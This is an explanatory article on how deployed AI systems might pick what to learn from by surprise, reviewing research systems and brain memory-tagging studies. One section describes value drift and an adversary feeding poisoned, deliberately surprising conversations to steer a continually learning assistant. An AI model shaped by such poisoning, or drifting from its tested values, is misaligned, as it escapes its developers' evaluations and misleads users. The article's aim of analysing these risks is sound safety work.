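# Learning from Surprising Interactions: Risks of Value Drift and Manipulation

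## What does it mean to learn from what is surprising?

A language model usually stops learning before it is released. Its developer trains it on text, freezes its weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output), tests it and releases it. Conversations with users then don't change the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that this freezing is important because it means people use the same model that the testers examined.

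Some systems no longer fit this pattern. A deployed learner is an AI system that keeps changing its weights or stored memory after release, based on what it encounters in use. The essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* similarly requires what it calls a continual learner to undergo "persistent updates during deployment". Such a system encounters far more than it can usefully keep, so it needs a rule for choosing what to learn from. One candidate is to keep whatever the system predicted badly, on the reasoning that it would learn little from material it already predicts well. The choice of rule also determines which people and events shape the system.

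### Two places to keep a lesson

A deployed learner can store what it learns in the model's weights or outside the model, as text or records that the model uses later. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists weights, the model's current input text, memory banks, the surrounding program code, and tools. All of these except the weights are outside the model.

Both kinds are already in use. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes a memory that later chats start from. The user can read a summary of it and correct it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheduled process for AI agents, with the option for a person to review each change first. Cursor, which makes a code editor, changes the weights instead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues,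 explains that the company gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with its coding model, turns the users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and ships a new version as often as every five hours. None of these companies describes using surprise to choose what to learn from, but research systems discussed later do use it.

Where a model stores what it learns matters most when something goes wrong. If a stored document is harmful, someone can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series on continual learning, adds that a person can read a text memory, whereas changes to weights tend to be inscrutable and may carry the model arbitrarily far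 from the version that passed its tests. These differences are only tendencies, since some stored memories consist of internal activations that no one can read directly. A change to shared weights also affects every user, while one user's memory file normally affects only that user.

The running example is an invented assistant that has 10,000 conversations a day. Each night it scores all of them for surprise and trains its weights on only the 500 with the highest scores, giving each the same influence. In the morning the updated model serves every user.

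### Measures of surprise

Surprise here is a number and doesn't imply any feeling. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collected 18 mathematical definitions from brain and behaviour research and found no consensus on which is right. Four measures matter for AI systems that learn.

**Surprisal** is the natural one for text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surprisal of the token that actually comes is the negative logarithm of its probability:

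$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model thought certain scores zero, and the score grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Suppose the assistant has helped someone with a broken printer and asks whether it works now. With invented probabilities, natural logarithms and one token per word, two possible answers come out like this:

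| User's reply | Probability of each word | Surprisal of each word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes thank you" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.69, 0.92, 0.11 | 0.57 |
| "It started singing" | 0.05, 0.02, 0.001 | 3.00, 3.91, 6.91 | 4.61 |

An average of 4.61 is equivalent to picking each word from 100 equally likely candidates. For the polite reply, the equivalent is fewer than two candidates. Averaging stops long texts from scoring high merely because they are long, but it can hide a single surprising word. For example, one word with a probability of 0.001, among 99 that the model predicted perfectly, raises the average only to 0.07. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026), a method by which a language model trains on documents it reads, therefore averages over a sliding window of tokens. Choi also points out that surprisal takes almost no extra computation, because developers already minimise it in training and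 a model can compute it whenever it processes text. The running example uses surprisal averaged over the conversation.

**Temporal-difference error**, or TD error, belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The system keeps a value estimate $V(s)$ for each situation $s$, a prediction of the total reward still to come. One step later it knows more, and the TD error is the gap:

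$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount, slightly below one, on later rewards. Suppose the system expected 10, received 1, and now expects 5 more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 1 + 4.5 − 10 = −4.5. Rules that select by TD error normally ignore the sign, so outcomes that are better or worse than expected by the same amount count equally. TD error can't be computed without rewards, and a chat assistant has none unless its developer supplies them.

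**Uncertainty** describes the system before the outcome is known. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent is uncertain, and has a surprisal of 0.69 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who puts it at 1 per cent is confident, and has a surprisal of 4.61 if it rains. Selecting by uncertainty would favour the first forecaster's days, while selecting by surprisal would favour the rare days when it rains despite the second forecaster's prediction. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) proposes replacing TD error with uncertainty, partly because the two pick out different experiences.

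**The size of the gradient** measures how strongly an example pushes the learner to change. The gradient lists, for each adjustable number in the model, how much the error would change if that number changed slightly. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses its size as the surprise score for a memory module that keeps learning while the model reads, and *Mela* (2026) adopts the same definition. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for teaching language models a series of tasks, argues that text with high surprisal also produces large gradients. This is broadly right, but the two measures can diverge for very unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million has twice the surprisal of a token at one in a thousand, yet both push about equally hard on the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

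Hazard and colleagues call their score "Bayesian surprise", but their formula is for average surprisal. In the taxonomy by Modirshanechi and colleagues, Bayesian surprise means how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a surprisal of 0.69 nats at every toss, but no Bayesian surprise in this second sense, because the tosses teach them nothing about the coin.

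Novelty is also different from surprise, though Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complained in *Novelty or Surprise?* that the literature used the two words more or less interchangeably. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, defines an event as novel if it has seldom occurred and surprising if it was unexpected given the circumstances. For example, "Happy New Year" is a familiar phrase, but it is surprising in July. A user's first message in Faroese is novel, but it is much less surprising if the user has just announced a switch to Faroese.

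### Gate, priority and weight

Once a system has a score, it can use it in three ways, and they have different consequences for whatever scores low.

A gate lets the system store or train on an item only if its surprise is high enough. A rejected item has no effect on the system. The assistant in the running example has a gate, so conversation number 500 counts fully and number 501 does not count at all.

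A priority sets how often the system returns to an item it has already stored. Many reinforcement learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw examples to train on again. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, distinguished the choice of what to store from the choice of what to replay, and dealt only with replay. Their rule gives item $i$ this chance of selection:

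$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

The priority $p_i$ is the size of the item's TD error plus a small constant, so even a perfectly predicted item can still be drawn. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling. If two items have priorities 4 and 1, an $\alpha$ of 1 splits the draws 80 to 20, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 splits them 67 to 33, and an $\alpha$ of 0 makes both items equally likely to be drawn.

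A weight scales the change that an item makes when the system trains on it. In the memory module of Behrouz and colleagues every input makes some change, and a surprising one makes a larger change because the gradient itself is the update. A refined version of the rule also carries over part of the recent surprise:

$$g_t = \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t$$

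$M$ is the memory, $g_t$ is the gradient of its error $\ell$ on the new input $x_t$, $S_t$ is the change made to the memory, and $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are settings that the model adjusts as it reads. These equations omit a term in the complete design that lets the memory's old contents decay. The carry-over exists because the useful part of a passage often follows the surprising part. As a result, what the memory records just after a surprise depends partly on that surprise.

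Real systems combine these uses, sometimes in opposite directions. Schaul and colleagues recognised that replaying surprising items more often changes what the learner learns, as well as how fast, so they added a correcting weight that shrinks the update for items the system draws often. At full strength, an item that comes up four times as often gets a quarter of the update each time. They start with a partial correction and reach full strength only at the end of training. A deployed learner never finishes training, so anyone who borrows the method has to decide how much correction to apply throughout. Choi uses surprisal to decide whether a passage enters, and a separate check, in which the model questions itself about the passage, to set how strongly the system learns from it.

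### Fixed thresholds and relative rules

There are two ways to set a gate's cut-off. One is a fixed threshold, which Choi uses. In tests on the language model Qwen3-14B, the average surprisal was 1.25 for passages on familiar topics and about 2.2 for unfamiliar ones, and the threshold was 1.65. Once the model has learned a passage, its surprisal should fall below the threshold, so the system skips it the next time. If all the passages are familiar, the system skips them all.

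Hazard and colleagues select examples by how their scores rank within each task. Their replay buffer holds 2 per cent of the data, split equally among the tasks, and they fill each task's share with its highest-scoring examples, regardless of their absolute scores.

The assistant in the running example also follows a relative rule, "keep the top 5 per cent", which always selects some conversations, however unsurprising they are. On a dull day, when no conversation scores above 1.65, the rule still selects 500, most of them only slightly odd, while a fixed threshold of 1.65 would select none. On the day of a major public event, 3,000 conversations might score above 1.65. The fixed threshold would select all of them, but the relative rule would still select only 500 and exclude 2,500 that would have been selected the day before.

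A developer may well prefer the relative rule, since it makes the nightly cost of training predictable and needs no calibration. But under this rule, whether the model trains on a conversation depends on the other 9,999. And as the model learns, the threshold falls along with the scores, so some conversations always count as surprising.

Enrichment measures how such a rule changes the mix of examples. It is the share of one kind of item among the selected examples, divided by that kind's share of everything the system encountered. If 1 per cent of all conversations are in Welsh and 4 per cent of the selected ones are, Welsh has an enrichment of 4.

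### Values, drift and manipulation

The word "value" has two meanings here, and confusing them would make the evidence look stronger than it is. A value estimate is the $V(s)$ of the TD error, a forecast of reward. A model's values are the stable priorities and dispositions it shows across situations, such as whether it tells users unwelcome truths. A chess program that lowers its estimate of a position has changed only a forecast. The two meanings are easy to confuse because work on language models now uses value estimates too. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies prioritised replay to these models with the same formula for TD error. An experiment in which selective replay distorts value estimates shows that selection can bias learning, but not that a model's values have changed.

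Value drift is a change in a model's values after release that its developers did not intend, and it can happen without anyone trying to cause it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most who object have honest reasons, so over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less. In manipulation, someone causes the change deliberately. An adversary writes a poisoned item, which is an input designed to change the model in the way the adversary wants when the model learns from it. The resulting behaviour might be the same, but drift and manipulation may need different remedies because an adversary can adapt to a safeguard.

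The first worry is drift. Before release, developers can choose training material with the model's behavior in mind. After release, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues, the material is by default whatever comes up in the model's work. A surprise rule narrows that material further, to the conversations the model least expected. The 500 conversations that train the assistant each night might include a disproportionate number of emergencies, quarrels, elaborate role-plays and arguments over refusals, so the assistant would learn how to treat all users from the least typical ones. Each night's change might be small, but each night's training starts from the previous night's model, and after some months the assistant might be more suspicious, or more pliable, than the one its developers tested.

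The second worry is manipulation. An adversary who knows that the assistant learns from what it predicts badly could use an ordinary account to send material odd enough to rank among the day's top 500 and designed to teach the assistant a particular lesson. They would not need to break into the developer's systems or tamper with a training set. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a malicious user can feed such items to a deployed learner one at a time, which makes them harder to catch than in a service where customers submit a whole training set that a filter can examine at once.

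## Which AI systems choose memories by surprise?

Both worries depend on a system using surprise to select what it learns. Several research systems do this, though they differ in what they score and how long they retain what they learn. The closest to the invented assistant is SuRe, which uses a language model's own surprisal to choose which texts the model will train on again.

### SuRe: surprisal with a quota for each task

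Hazard and colleagues designed SuRe to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a neural network trains on something new. In their main test, they train T5-Large, a Google language model, on 15 language tasks one after another, with 1,000 examples for each, and then measure its accuracy on all 15. Accuracy is 7.4 per cent with no protection against forgetting, and 76.3 per cent when the model trains on all the tasks at once, which avoids the problem.

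Before the model trains on a new task, it reads all of the task's training examples, and SuRe computes the average surprisal of each full text. The highest-scoring examples fill the task's equal share of the replay buffer. A buffer of 300 examples therefore holds 150 per task when there are two tasks and 20 per task when there are 15. The model then trains on the new task in batches of 64 examples, and at every second step the batch also includes 32 examples from the buffer.

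The full method adds slow averaging. The model's original weights stay frozen, and all the learning happens in two small sets of extra weights. The fast set trains in the usual way. The slow set, which the finished model uses, trails behind it:

$$\theta^{\text{slow}}_t = \beta\,\theta^{\text{slow}}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{fast}}_t$$

With $\beta$ at 0.995, each step moves the slow weights half a per cent of the way towards the fast ones, so a change that later batches soon reverse has little effect on the slow weights. Raising $\beta$ to 0.999 makes the slow weights lag too far behind, and accuracy drops to about 58 per cent.

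Reservoir replay, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, reached 69.1 per cent. Selecting by surprise instead, without slow averaging, reached 72.1. Adding slow averaging to reservoir replay gave 72.5, so averaging helped slightly more than surprise. Surprise selection and averaging together gave 75.1. On a shorter series of four tasks, the choice of examples hardly mattered (77.2 against 76.9 per cent).

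The three-point gain over reservoir replay overstates what surprise contributes, because the reservoir has no quotas. Hazard and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which a random buffer and a surprise buffer both had equal quotas and both took in their new examples after each task. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Examples in buffer | Reservoir | Random, equal quotas | Most surprising, equal quotas |
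|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| 300 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| 1,500 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

At every buffer size, replacing the reservoir with a random buffer with quotas improved results more than replacing random examples with surprising ones. Choosing surprising examples gave no gain with the smallest buffer, possibly because its 150 places leave only ten for each task, and the ten most surprising texts may represent a task badly. A hundred places leave room for more ordinary texts. The advantage of choosing surprising examples grew as replay became less frequent, from 0.9 points at the highest replay rate tested to 1.7 points at the lowest.

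Accuracy depends heavily on which part of an example the system scores for surprise. When Hazard and colleagues computed surprisal on the correct label alone, accuracy fell to 61.2 per cent, well below random selection. A label is only a word or two, so every example with an unexpected label gets a high score. They think the buffer probably filled up with the few most surprising classes while others never got in. Scoring the whole text spreads the selection more widely. Averaging surprisal over the text's tokens also worked better than summing it (74.2 against 72.8 per cent), which favours long texts.

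Two smaller tests had conflicting results. With Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, surprise selection scored 68.5 per cent and ordinary replay 50.5, though the test used only one order of the tasks. In the other test, the model learned to predict unlabelled text from five academic fields, which is closer to how an assistant would learn from raw conversations. Surprise selection did not help there. Its average perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 15.72, compared with 15.66 for random selection.

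The theory behind SuRe doesn't settle the matter either. Hazard and colleagues derive an upper limit on forgetting that rises with the mismatch between the buffer and the past data. This seems to favour random sampling, since a random sample resembles the data it came from. They argue that surprising texts have large gradients, so a buffer full of them can reproduce the past data's effect on the weights even if it misrepresents how common each kind of text was. They acknowledge that they have no general proof of this and rely on the experiments.

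### Why earlier tests came out the other way

Two earlier comparisons found that surprise selection did worse than random sampling. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained a simulated car to get through five kinds of road junction, one kind after another. Alongside a small buffer of recent experience, the system had a long-term store, which they tried filling by several rules. The car lost its skill at earlier junctions when the store kept the experiences with the largest TD errors, but retained that skill when the store kept a random sample of all experience so far.

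Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprising experiences are the ones the system hasn't yet learned, so storing them does little to preserve what it has learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the experiences with the smallest errors also didn't work well. Storing the examples with the largest errors also worked fairly well when they taught a network to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time.

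The second comparison, *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (Araujo, Balabin and colleagues, 2022), trained BERT, an older language model, on five text-classification datasets in sequence and tested seven ways of choosing what to store in its memory. Surprise selection averaged 60.9 per cent accuracy and reservoir sampling 71.0. Results varied widely with the order of the datasets, from 53.7 to 69.4 per cent for surprise selection. On question answering, where the tasks were more alike, the two methods tied.

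Araujo and colleagues found that the surprise memory had filled up with examples from the most recent datasets, because new material is surprising when it arrives, and these had pushed out older examples. The model also badly forgot how to handle one dataset, a collection of questions from Yahoo, even though the memory held plenty of examples from it. The researchers suspect that those examples were unrepresentative. Larger memories narrowed the gap between the methods, which performed about equally well once the memory could hold half of all the data.

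The most obvious difference between these tests and SuRe is that SuRe combines surprise with quotas, which stop a new task from taking over the buffer. Neither earlier study did this. The measures of surprise also differ. Araujo and colleagues define surprise as the change, from one batch to the next, in how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. This is closer to uncertainty, as the term was used earlier, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. They also tested a rule that kept the batches with the largest errors on the correct label, and it scored 63.7 per cent, about seven points below the reservoir. Label-only scoring in SuRe fell about eight points below its reservoir even with quotas, so quotas alone don't make up for a poor measure of surprise. It is unknown whether full-text surprisal would work without quotas, because all of SuRe's surprise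 variants use them.

This is an important gap for a deployed learner. Quotas require known boundaries between tasks, which Hazard and colleagues name as their method's main limitation, and conversations don't come with task labels. The invented assistant takes the day's 500 highest scores from a single pool, as the systems that did badly did. If conversations about a popular new product scored high, they could take most of the places for several nights.

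### Titans and ATLAS: memory for one context

Titans, whose update rule appeared earlier, has no replay buffer and no gate. In this design Behrouz and colleagues place a small neural network inside a larger model to act as its memory. As the model reads, it turns each token into a key and a value, two lists of numbers that serve roughly as a cue and as what the cue should bring back. The memory trains itself to produce the value from the key, and its error is

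$$\ell(M; x_t) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The further the memory's answer is from the right value, the more the memory changes.

The carry-over from earlier surprises, known as momentum, can make one event count for much more than its first step. Suppose that the carry-over setting $\eta$ stays at 0.9 and nothing else surprising happens. The first change is then followed by another 0.9 times as large, then one 0.81 times as large, and so on, until the total reaches ten times the first change. Forgetting works against this. In the complete rule the old memory shrinks a little at each step:

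$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.01, about 37 per cent of the old contents would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. But the model adjusts both settings as it reads, so it can keep some passages for a long time and clear the memory when the subject changes.

Momentum and forgetting both help the memory module find facts in long documents. It scored 92.7 per cent on a test of this task, but 87.1 without momentum and 85.6 without forgetting. These results provide little evidence about whether surprise is a good basis for choosing memories. The gradient that measures surprise is also the update to the memory, so without it the memory would learn nothing.

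A memory that scores one token at a time can fail to capture the meaning of a passage. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later design, therefore updates the memory to reduce its error over a window of recent tokens, with a setting for each token that can exclude it from the calculation. With a window of one token and the same momentum, the update rule is the same as the one in Titans. ATLAS reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a test with contexts of 10 million tokens.

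Neither design changes the main model's weights while it reads. The ATLAS paper prefers to call the memory's learning memorisation rather than training, because what the memory learns typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. An odd passage could therefore affect how the model handles the rest of a long document, but the next user would start with a fresh memory. Lasting drift would require a developer to save the memory between sessions, or an agent to run for a very long time without a reset.

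It is also somewhat unclear how much such a memory can learn after release. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the design from its description because Google had not published the code. Adding the memory module consistently improved the model, but the complete system didn't always beat established ones. On film recommendations, it ranked slightly behind a standard method, which the paper attributes to having to cut the input into short chunks.

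Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen parts, which produce the keys and values, no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were small and filled in fewer than 6 per cent of the hidden words correctly, so the result may not hold for larger ones, but it does show that a memory can keep updating without improving the system.

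### Surprise gates for images, robots and speech

Several systems from 2026 use an actual gate. They add a separate memory to a pretrained model whose weights never change. Their developers often report how well the surprise score separates new from familiar items using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

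*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes an image classifier in which a small network predicts an image's whole internal representation from part of it. The system treats a large prediction error as surprise and stores only surprising images in memory. A periodic "sleep" phase then trains a simple classifier on the stored items. The surprise score separated familiar from new classes with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0.

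The gate's effect on learning was less striking. After training on 1,000 classes in 50 groups, the system recognised the oldest ones 84.2 per cent of the time with gated storage and 83.7 per cent when it stored everything. Mouchon ran each version once and interprets the result as halving storage with no measurable loss of accuracy, rather than as an improvement. Storing a random half of the examples might have worked as well, since keeping only three per class already gave 78.8 per cent. Replaying old material along with new mattered far more. When the system replayed only the last five groups, accuracy on the oldest classes fell to 41.2 per cent, which is worse than with no replay.

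A second system in the same work is closer to a chat assistant. A detector compares whatever the user shows or mentions with a store of known concepts. If the concept looks new, the assistant says it doesn't recognise it and asks the user to explain. It stores the explanation, and later instructions tell the model to use it over what it learned before release. The detector separated taught from untaught concepts with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's own statements of confidence. After a sleep phase moved 50 taught facts into the long-term store, the assistant answered 99.2 per cent of questions about them correctly.

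These scores work well for detecting new information and remembering what a user said about it, but they don't measure whether the user was right. The system also prompts the model to check whether a message states a fact worth remembering, but a false claim stated confidently could pass that check.

The best evidence that choosing memories by surprise can work better than choosing them at random comes from robots. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a memory gate that compares each new moment of video with the preceding 64. The gate stores a short clip wherever the difference peaks above a threshold, and it kept 1.7 per cent of all frames. The robot then answered questions about what it had seen, such as the colour of the hat worn by someone who had opened a door for it. It got 79.6 per cent right, compared with 76.1 per cent when it stored the same number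 of clips at random or at regular intervals, and 71.1 per cent with no clips.

The advantage over random storage is modest, but the comparison is fair because each method had the same storage budget. The advantage may also depend on the questions asked. Gorlo and colleagues point out that people tend to refer to surprising events, which suits a memory that keeps them. The same score found the boundaries between events well in general videos, with an F1 score of 0.833 (F1 combines missed boundaries and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1). On Olympic sports videos its F1 was only 0.423, and several other methods did better. Another drawback of the short comparison window is that something that keeps reappearing will trigger storage each time.

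In speech the gate could even do harm. Mouchon and Lainault (2026), in *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization*, built a system that works out who is speaking in a live recording. It compares each voice with those it has already heard, and either assigns it to a known speaker, creates a new one, or postpones the decision. The AUROC was 0.866, lower than for images because short recordings from a distant microphone are noisy. The table gives the error rates in per cent, where lower is better:

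| System | Office meetings | Broadcasts and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 22.9 | 9.9 |
| Surprise gate alone | 20.8 | 11.1 |
| Surprise gate with full replay | 18.1 | 8.0 |

On broadcasts, the gate worsened results until the system also replayed the whole recording so far, which let it settle the decisions it had postponed. The test covered only three meetings and five broadcast sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain. When Mouchon and Lainault repeated surprising or recent voice samples more often during replay, the system began to mistake one speaker for several, because the repeated samples looked like extra people. The system erases its memory after every meeting, so no lasting drift is possible.

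Gorlo and colleagues mention D-Mem, a 2026 memory system for language agents that estimates reward prediction error to decide which inputs to add to the agent's store of knowledge. Of the gated memories described here, it is the closest in purpose to an assistant that learns from conversations. However, D-Mem changes a store outside the model, while the invented assistant changes its own weights.

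### What commercial assistants disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor don't mention surprise when they describe how their systems learn from use, so none of the three is known to use a surprise gate. This is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because three companies are a small sample and a product announcement can leave out how a system ranks its data. A company could also use surprise without a gate. Many reinforcement learning methods scale each update by how far the reward differed from the expected reward, so unexpected reactions change the model more than expected ones. A coding assistant that learned this way could train on every session and still learn most from the surprising ones.

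## How do brains tag experiences for keeping?

Brains, like deployed learners, take in far more than they can keep. A new memory is fragile and fades within hours unless the brain turns it into a more lasting form, a process called consolidation. Part of the selection seems to depend on tags, which are brief changes that an experience leaves in the brain. A tag only makes a memory a candidate for keeping, and events before or after the experience can decide whether it lasts. A surprise gate, by contrast, accepts or rejects each item based only on that item's own score.

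### Tags at the synapse

The theory began with synapses, the connections between neurons. Repeated stimulation strengthens a synapse, and researchers use this strengthening as a model of memory. It has an early form that lasts less than three hours and a late form that can last for days or longer. The late form requires new proteins, which a neuron makes mostly in its cell body, far from many of its synapses. To explain how the proteins end up at the right synapses, Frey and Morris proposed in *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation* (1997) that stimulation leaves a tag at the synapse, and that the tag captures proteins when they become available.

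*Synapses tagged, memories kept* (Bin Ibrahim, Wang and Sajikumar, 2024) describes how Frey and Morris tested this in slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming many kinds of memory. They used two separate sets of nerve fibres that reached the same neurons. They stimulated the first set strongly, and an hour later they did the same to the second set while a drug blocked protein production. The strengthening of the second set's synapses should have faded, but it lasted, apparently because the tagged synapses captured proteins that the neurons had made after the first stimulation.

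Weak stimulation normally produces only the early form, but its effect also lasted if the other fibres received strong stimulation. Later work showed that the strong stimulation could come second. So whether a synapse stays strong can depend on what happens afterwards at other synapses on the same neuron.

The supply of proteins is limited. When researchers stimulate three sets of synapses together, the sets compete, and sometimes none of them gets enough. It is less certain how long the proteins remain available. In *Beyond boundaries*, weak stimulation still had a lasting effect when it came nine hours after the strong stimulation. This suggests that the proteins can last much longer than researchers had thought, but not that the tag does, because the tag formed only when the weak stimulation arrived.

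### How a new place can rescue a weak memory

Behavioural tagging is the same idea applied to whole experiences. In *Induction of Long-Term Memory by Exposure to Novelty Requires Protein Synthesis* (2007), Moncada and Viola placed rats on a low platform and gave them a mild electric shock when they stepped down. A rat that remembered the shock waited longer before stepping down again. After this weak training, the rats remembered the shock at 15 minutes, but not at an hour or the next day.

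Some of the rats also spent five minutes exploring an unfamiliar box. The box had nothing to do with the shock, but exploring it at the right time made the memory last until the next day:

| When the rat explored the new box | Memory of the shock the next day |
|---|---|
| 2 hours before training | No |
| 1 hour before | Yes |
| 30 minutes before | No |
| Immediately after | No |
| 15 minutes after | Yes |
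| 1 hour after | Moderate |
| 2 hours after | No |

Moncada and Viola suggest that exploring too close in time to the training may disturb or reset the tag. The box had to be new, since exploring it had no effect on rats that had spent half an hour there the day before. The effect also disappeared when the researchers blocked protein production in the hippocampus right after the exploration, or blocked certain dopamine receptors there beforehand. Exploring the box didn't improve the memory of a stronger shock, which the rats remembered anyway.

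This result doesn't always fit the machine designs that resemble it. The novel event was the visit to the box, but it rescued the memory of a different event that happened at about the same time. A surprise gate would keep the visit but could discard the other, ordinary event. The momentum in Titans is a closer match because it carries the effect of a surprise over to the text that follows. Even in animals, closeness in time isn't always enough. *Cellular tagging as a neural network mechanism for behavioural tagging* found that in mice the rescue also depends on overlap between the neurons that respond to the two events.

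### Ripples during reward and sleep

Another kind of tag may involve patterns of activity across many neurons. When a rodent stops running, its hippocampus produces short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. During a ripple, neurons that fired one after another as the animal moved along a path can fire again in a similar order but much faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

In *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (2023), Yang, Sun and colleagues studied which experiences the brain replays. They recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in mice that alternated between the two arms of a figure-8 maze to get water. The neurons' activity changed gradually over a session, even when the mouse was in the same place, so the researchers could use it to work out both where the mouse was and which trial it was on, to within a block of five trials.

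They also checked that this gradual change wasn't just noise. For comparison, they simulated neurons whose firing varied randomly from trial to trial. They then tested, for both the real and simulated neurons, whether a decoder could place a block of trials it hadn't seen in training. Since the correct block was missing from the training data, the best possible answer was a neighbouring block, an error of 1. The average error was 1.51 blocks for the real neurons and 4.07 for the simulated ones.

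Ripples occurred on only some trials, mostly while the mice were in the reward area. About a third of the ripples clearly replayed a run through the maze, most often the one the mouse had just finished. The trials that the mice replayed most in the maze were also the ones they replayed most when they slept afterwards, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Replay during sleep before the maze showed no such match. Replay in the maze also predicted replay in later sleep better than the other measures the researchers tried, such as the strength of the brain rhythm that accompanies running.

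Yang and colleagues suggest that a ripple during a pause tags the trial for further replay in sleep. The correlation fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the researchers recorded ripples without adding or blocking any. Something else about a trial might make the brain replay it both during the pause and in sleep.

The experiment also didn't test surprise. The possible tags came when the mice paused for an ordinary reward, in a maze that stayed the same throughout. Yang and colleagues treat this as a strength, since differences in novelty or reward can't explain why some trials were replayed more than others. But the experiment doesn't show what does explain the difference. The study therefore supports the idea that brains select some experiences early and then rehearse them, but not the idea that they select by surprise.

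An earlier experiment on rats suggests that ripples follow learning as well as novelty. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, trained rats to find chocolate cereal in three arms of an eight-arm maze. A comparison group found cereal in every arm, so those rats had no locations to learn. For four days, both groups had more ripples in their sleep than rats that never entered the maze. The comparison group's rate then returned to normal, but the trained rats' rate rose again after the sixth session, when they were already making fewer errors. The trained rats with the most ripples tended to do best the next day. Novelty could explain the early rise in both groups, but it doesn't easily explain the later rise in the trained rats.

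Human sleep may rehearse experiences differently. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 17 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Each patient learned a short picture story about people and things that some of the recorded neurons were known to respond to. Those neurons became active together again in deep sleep, especially during ripples, but not in the order of the story. The patients remembered about 94 per cent of the story the next morning, so the experiment provides little evidence about why people keep some parts of an experience and lose others.

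### Do striking events help people remember ordinary ones?

The best recent evidence for behavioural tagging in humans comes from Lin and colleagues, who published ten experiments with 648 people in 2025. Science News' *Striking moments make previous memories stronger* describes one of them. Participants looked at pictures of animals and tools, and later saw similar pictures that each carried a reward. Some people earned large rewards for animals and small ones for tools, and others the reverse. In a surprise test the next day, people remembered about 50 per cent of the earlier animals if animals had later earned large rewards, and 45 per cent if they had earned small ones. Larger rewards did not improve memory for the earlier tools, possibly because people remembered them well anyway.

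Memory depended on more than the size of the reward. According to Neuroscience News' *Emotional Events Rescue Weak Memories, Making Them Last Longer*, stronger learning about the rewards improved memory for what came afterwards, but not for what came before. Earlier pictures benefited more when they resembled the rewarded ones, as measured by an image-recognition network. A striking event seems to strengthen earlier memories mainly when they are related to it.

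Other human studies have found no effect. Raza, Schomaker and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive and retroactive effects of novelty and rest on memory*, asked people to explore a virtual environment shortly before or after they studied a list of words. The environment was new to some people, while others had explored it the day before. Novelty didn't improve memory on any measure, either immediately or a day later, and the statistics favoured no benefit. Quiet rest did improve immediate recall. *No effect of novel exploration on the consolidation of extinction learning* also found no benefit from novelty when people were learning that something they had come to fear was now safe. *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory* retested an earlier experiment similar to the one with animals and tools, and cast doubt on the earlier result.

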